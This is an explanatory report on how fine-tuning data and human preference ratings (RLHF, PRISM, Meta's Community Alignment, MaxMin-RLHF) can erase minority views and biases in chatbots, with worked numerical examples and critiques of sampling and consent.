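After training on tweets, the models' average score was close to the neutral value of 50, but individual scores ranged from 36.7 to 70.3. Half the models fell below 50 and now linked the stereotypes more often with straight or cisgender people. Felkner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has defined what a score below 50 means. Measured by distance from 50, tweets still did better than news, but by an average of 1.7 points instead of 7.7, and for only ten of the 16 models.

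The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the text. The researchers found tweets by searching for the numbers of bills restricting trans rights and for hashtags such as #transrightsarehumanrights. They did not check whether the writers were LGBTQ+, and many may have been supporters who weren't. Tweets that campaign for a group also differ from news in style and purpose, and a news article may quote the group's opponents. A fairer comparison would match the subject and type of writing, for example with opinion columns by LGBTQ+ and other journalists.

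Fine-tuning helped most with stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people as a whole and much less with those about smaller groups, such as non-binary and asexual people. Fine-tuning on news articles increased the average bias against asexual people, whose bias scores were already the highest. Felkner and colleagues suggest labelling the fine-tuning text by identity and balancing it across groups, so that the best-known groups do not dominate.

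The largest fine-tuned model had 1.5 billion parameters, and all the models date from 2022 or earlier, so the scores do not describe current chatbots. The test is also hard to repeat on many commercial systems, because it needs the probability of every word in a given sentence. Polite replies from a chatbot trained to avoid offensive answers would not show whether it still assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability.

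The survey and the tweets also differ in what people agreed to. Survey respondents read a consent form that explained how the researchers would use short extracts from their answers. The tweets were public, and the researchers followed Twitter's terms and removed identifying details, but posting a hashtag in support of trans rights does not imply consent to train a language model on the tweet. Text by members of a community can improve a model without the community having any say in how it is used, so the tweets are better described as web-scraped data than as community-engaged collection.

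## Minority opinions in the ratings that shape chatbots: PRISM and Community Alignment

Developers train chatbots on people's judgements as well as on text. Aya's volunteers wrote examples of good answers, whereas in preference training people compare answers that a model has written, and developers train the chatbot to give the kind that people preferred. A minority opinion can disappear because raters never see an answer that expresses it, or because the training may discard it even when the ratings record it accurately.

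### How ratings become a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) analyse in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. A model writes two answers to the same question, and a person chooses the better one. After collecting many such choices, developers train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a numerical score, or reward. The rewards should predict people's choices:

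probability that a rater prefers A to B = σ(reward of A − reward of B),

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the formula for academic references. If the rewards are equal, each answer should win half the time. Finally, the developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn a high average reward.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to a question and 30% prefer answer B. The reward model fits these ratings perfectly if A's reward is 0.85 higher than B's, because σ(0.85) = 0.70. If B's reward is 0 and A's is 0.85, a chatbot that answers A with probability p gets an average reward of 0.85p. This is highest when p is 1, so training pushes the chatbot to answer A every time. The minority's answer, which still had some probability in the earlier 90/10 example, now has none. Xiao and colleagues point out that the same thing happens even with a 51/49 split.

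As in the 90/10 example, recruiting more people in the same ratio only makes the estimate more precise. The margin of error on A's share falls from about 9 percentage points with 100 raters to about 1 point with 10,000. But A still has the higher reward, and the chatbot still gives A every time.

In practice, developers add a penalty for moving far from the original model, mainly so that the chatbot does not exploit errors in the reward model. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty. For the two answers above, the best result under the penalty is

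new odds of A = original odds of A × (0.7/0.3)^(1/β).

| Original model's probability of A | β | Probability of A after training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 70% |
| 90% | 1 | 95% |
| 10% | 1 | 21% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 99.98% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 99.8% |

Only the first row matches the raters, and that match requires an original model that favors neither answer. A weak penalty (a small β) makes the answers almost unanimous, while a stronger one preserves the original model's leaning, which can override the majority, as in the third row. If the original model never gives B, the trained model won't either, whatever the ratings.

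Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a term that favours variety, chosen so that the ideal result is 70/30. Their first version made the text of one small model, OPT-1.3B, far less natural, because it also favoured variety among meaningless strings of words. A second version applies the term only to answers that already have a fairly high probability in the original model. By their own measure, this version reduced the mismatch between the chatbot's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. But it excludes answers that the original model rarely gives, so it would do little for the rarest opinions.

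### PRISM: 1,500 people rate 21 models

To study how much ratings depend on the rater, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) created *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants first completed a survey about their background and values. The researchers then asked each of them to have six conversations with language models: two on any topic, two about something important to them, and two about a subject that divided their community or country. Participants earned £9 an hour, and the whole task took 70 minutes on average.

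Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave them no guidelines on what made an answer good. PRISM has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers, each linked by an ID code to the rater's survey responses. Without these links, researchers couldn't tell whether the people outvoted on one question are also outvoted on the next.

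Models ranked differently depending on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the United States, a Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and a Mistral model was seven places higher in Africa. Rankings also varied with the type of conversation. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

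Some of these shifts are probably noise. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people, the order of the top ten models varied a great deal. The regional groups can also be narrow. For example, 94% of the Middle Eastern group came from Israel. But differences in what people asked about do not explain all the disagreement, because people who asked nearly the same question still differed in which answers they liked. One such question, whether God exists, came from seven religious and seven non-religious participants.

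Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a panel of participants choose one model for everybody. In the US data, panels of 100 white people chose models that suited the population better on average than those chosen by representative panels of the same size, but suited non-white people worse. No model pleased most people. When participants in the US sample chose between the most popular model and three others picked at random, they preferred the most popular one 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

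The models date from 2023, so the rankings are only of historical interest. The sample excludes people who aren't fluent in English, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it is disproportionately white, Western and educated. This is partly because the study included larger samples from the UK and the US, roughly matched to each country's census.

### When all the answers are alike

Ratings can record a minority preference only if one of the candidate answers satisfies it. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want comfort that draws on their faith, and others a secular reply. If all the candidates are secular, a religious rater can only pick the best of them, and the dataset gains another vote for a secular answer.

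Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, studied this problem in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. One was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3, and the researchers had selected the other three to express different values.

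Most of the requests used one of two scales that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise autonomy and diversity.

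People within each country varied widely on both scales, but the five countries resembled one another. Zhang and colleagues then gave the same requests to 21 language models and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. The models' range covered only 41% of people. (To calculate this, the researchers took the lowest model score on each scale and counted the people who scored at least that high on both.)

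The 41% figure excludes every choice of Llama's default answer. Those choices ranged from 35% of the total in India to 61% in the United States. Zhang and colleagues reasonably excluded them because the default usually expressed the same values as one of the other answers, so counting it would have given one side two of the four options. But the exclusion also removes many cases where people liked what a model normally writes, so 41% probably understates how many people the models suited. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the figure may not hold for current ones.

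When a model wrote four answers to a request independently, an average of only 15% of these sets included a traditional answer, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. If every answer had the same chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%, since 1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15. At that rate, a rater would have to read 23 answers to have a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one.

### Asking one model for varied answers

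Zhang and colleagues address this by having one model write all four answers together, with an instruction that they should "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The instruction does not name any values, yet the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%.

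To test whether this helped training, they used opening questions from PRISM and three sets of candidate answers. Llama 3.3 wrote one set independently and another with the new instruction, and the third was PRISM's original answers from 21 models. In place of the raters, GPT-4o chose whichever answer best expressed a given value. The researchers trained models on these choices, and GPT-4o then judged whether the trained model or the original model expressed the value better. A score of 50% means training made no difference.

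The table gives the results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained with direct preference optimisation, a common technique that trains a model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model.

| Value to learn | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, varied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
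| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with three other training methods and a smaller model. Varied answers gave the best result in 31 of the 32 comparisons. Using 21 models instead of one helped much less, because their answers tended to reflect the same values.

These are large gains, but GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, so the test does not show that people would prefer the trained models. The task was also easier than the real one because all the simulated raters wanted the same thing. If real raters split 70/30 between a religious and a secular reply, the split would show up in the ratings if the answers were varied, but a single reward model would still score the majority's choice higher.

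The varied answers are also still a model's approximation of what people with different values want. In an earlier pilot with about 200 people per country, participants could describe a better answer if none of those offered suited them, which is impossible when raters can only choose.

### Who rated the answers for Community Alignment

Meta used varied answers to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 questions, which lets researchers measure disagreement directly. In PRISM, people mostly wrote their own questions, so few of them rated the same answers. Community Alignment's raters earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education.

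Even with this budget, a balanced sample was hard to get. Meta aimed to match each country's existing users of generative AI, which left out everyone else. In India, 69% of the raters were men. People over 55 had trouble with the software and needed help by video call. All raters needed some English to read the instructions and explain their choices. In France, half of the raters had at least started a graduate degree, and only 6.5% had no more than a secondary education. Zhang and colleagues therefore also released a smaller set of 2,215 raters balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance it by education.

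A second round of recruitment sought people missing from the first, including those with less education. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a small reward model 25 times on part of this data, leaving out different raters each time. When the training data left out raters with at most a secondary education, the model predicted their choices much less accurately than those of other unseen raters.

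These raters wrote English as well as the others and discussed similar subjects. However, nearly all of them came from the second round, so how they were recruited may explain the gap better than their education does. Either way, a reward model that predicts most raters well can still fail for a group that joined late.

The reward models also relied on shortcuts. They tended to score longer answers higher, and on PRISM they learned to recognise the style of language models that raters usually liked. They are therefore likely to mispredict the choices of someone who prefers a brief reply, or one from an unpopular model, even if the data include many such people.

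### Do the two projects count as community-engaged?

PRISM and Community Alignment both fit Hall and colleagues' description of top-down collection, because researchers set the task and recruited individuals to do it. In PRISM, participants chose what to discuss, described how an ideal chatbot would behave, and could withdraw their data. In Community Alignment, they rated answers to set questions and then wrote their own questions. But in neither project did participants decide what the researchers measured or who could use the results.

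Kirk and colleagues call this participation "thin". They paid people for their work and listened to their opinions, but could not give them a share of the profits or any power over the chatbots that companies release. An outside advisory group reviewed Meta's plans for Community Alignment, but that review did not give the raters a say either.

People who take part as individuals are limited in what they can object to. The disability organisations that worked with Microsoft could discuss what good representation meant and choose their own themes. A Prolific participant who thinks a question is badly framed has no way to consult others from the same group and change it. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* cites a stricter view, that rating things on scales chosen by researchers is not participation at all. The two scales in Meta's survey could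 show how religious an answer people want, but not whether blind people find it usable.

A representative sample also includes few people from small groups. A group that makes up 1% of a country would have about 30 members in a national sample of 3,000, and only about ten of them would see any particular request. Ten people are too few to learn much about the group's opinions, let alone about disagreements within it.

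Both projects are therefore better described as broad sampling than as community-engaged collection. Broad sampling can reveal disagreement within a group that goes unrecorded when a single lead speaks for the group.

### Separate rewards for groups and individuals

When a dataset records who disagrees, developers no longer have to combine all the ratings into one reward. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves mathematically that a single reward cannot represent groups with conflicting preferences, and shows that training on one reward favours the majority. It proposes learning separate rewards and choosing the policy that does best for the worst-off group.

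Suppose 70% of people give answer A a score of 5 and answer B a score of 1, the other 30% do the reverse, and everyone gives a compromise, C, a score of 3. A has the highest average, 3.8, but the smaller group gives it only 1. The max-min rule selects C, which gets 3 from both groups. The average then falls to 3, because the majority gets an answer it scores 3 instead of 5. The rule also works only if someone has written an acceptable compromise.

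*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) divides current methods into two kinds. Some use information about the raters to learn a reward for each group or person. Others replace the single reward score with a distribution, which distinguishes an answer everyone finds mediocre from one that half the raters love and half hate. Comparisons between answers do not reliably determine both the average and the spread on their own, so the paper adds coarse labels of each answer's quality.

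Even with a separate reward model for each group, the majority's preference within a group still overrides the minority's. Suppose 1,000 people belong to two groups. In the larger group, 640 of 800 people prefer A, and in the smaller one, 140 of 200 prefer B. A single reward model gives everybody A, which suits 700 people. Separate models give A to the larger group and B to the smaller one, which suits 780. But 160 of the 300 people who prefer B are in the larger group and still get A, and the 60 people in the smaller group who prefer A now get B.

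*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) raises a related objection to group-based methods. They need stable and coherent groups, but people's preferences change, and it can be unclear who belongs to which group. The survey by Zhang and colleagues supports the objection. People differed far more within countries than between them, so a separate reward model for each country would have missed most of the disagreement about these everyday requests.

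One alternative is to train several reward models without assigning any of them to a named group. For the 70/30 question, seven of ten models might score A higher and the other three might score B higher. Another alternative is to learn a separate reward for each person, which avoids averaging people together but needs many ratings from everyone. The median participant contributed six conversations to PRISM and 26 to Community Alignment, while a new user has contributed none. Learning individual rewards also requires a company to store what it has learned about each user's religion or politics.

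Developers still have to decide how the chatbot should handle the disagreement. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that a method can use diverse ratings and still select one acceptable answer and discard the rest. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends first recording who disagrees with whom, on which questions and with how much confidence. The right response may depend on the question. A chatbot could present both sides of a public policy dispute, but a grieving person probably wants one kind of comfort, and the chatbot could ask which.
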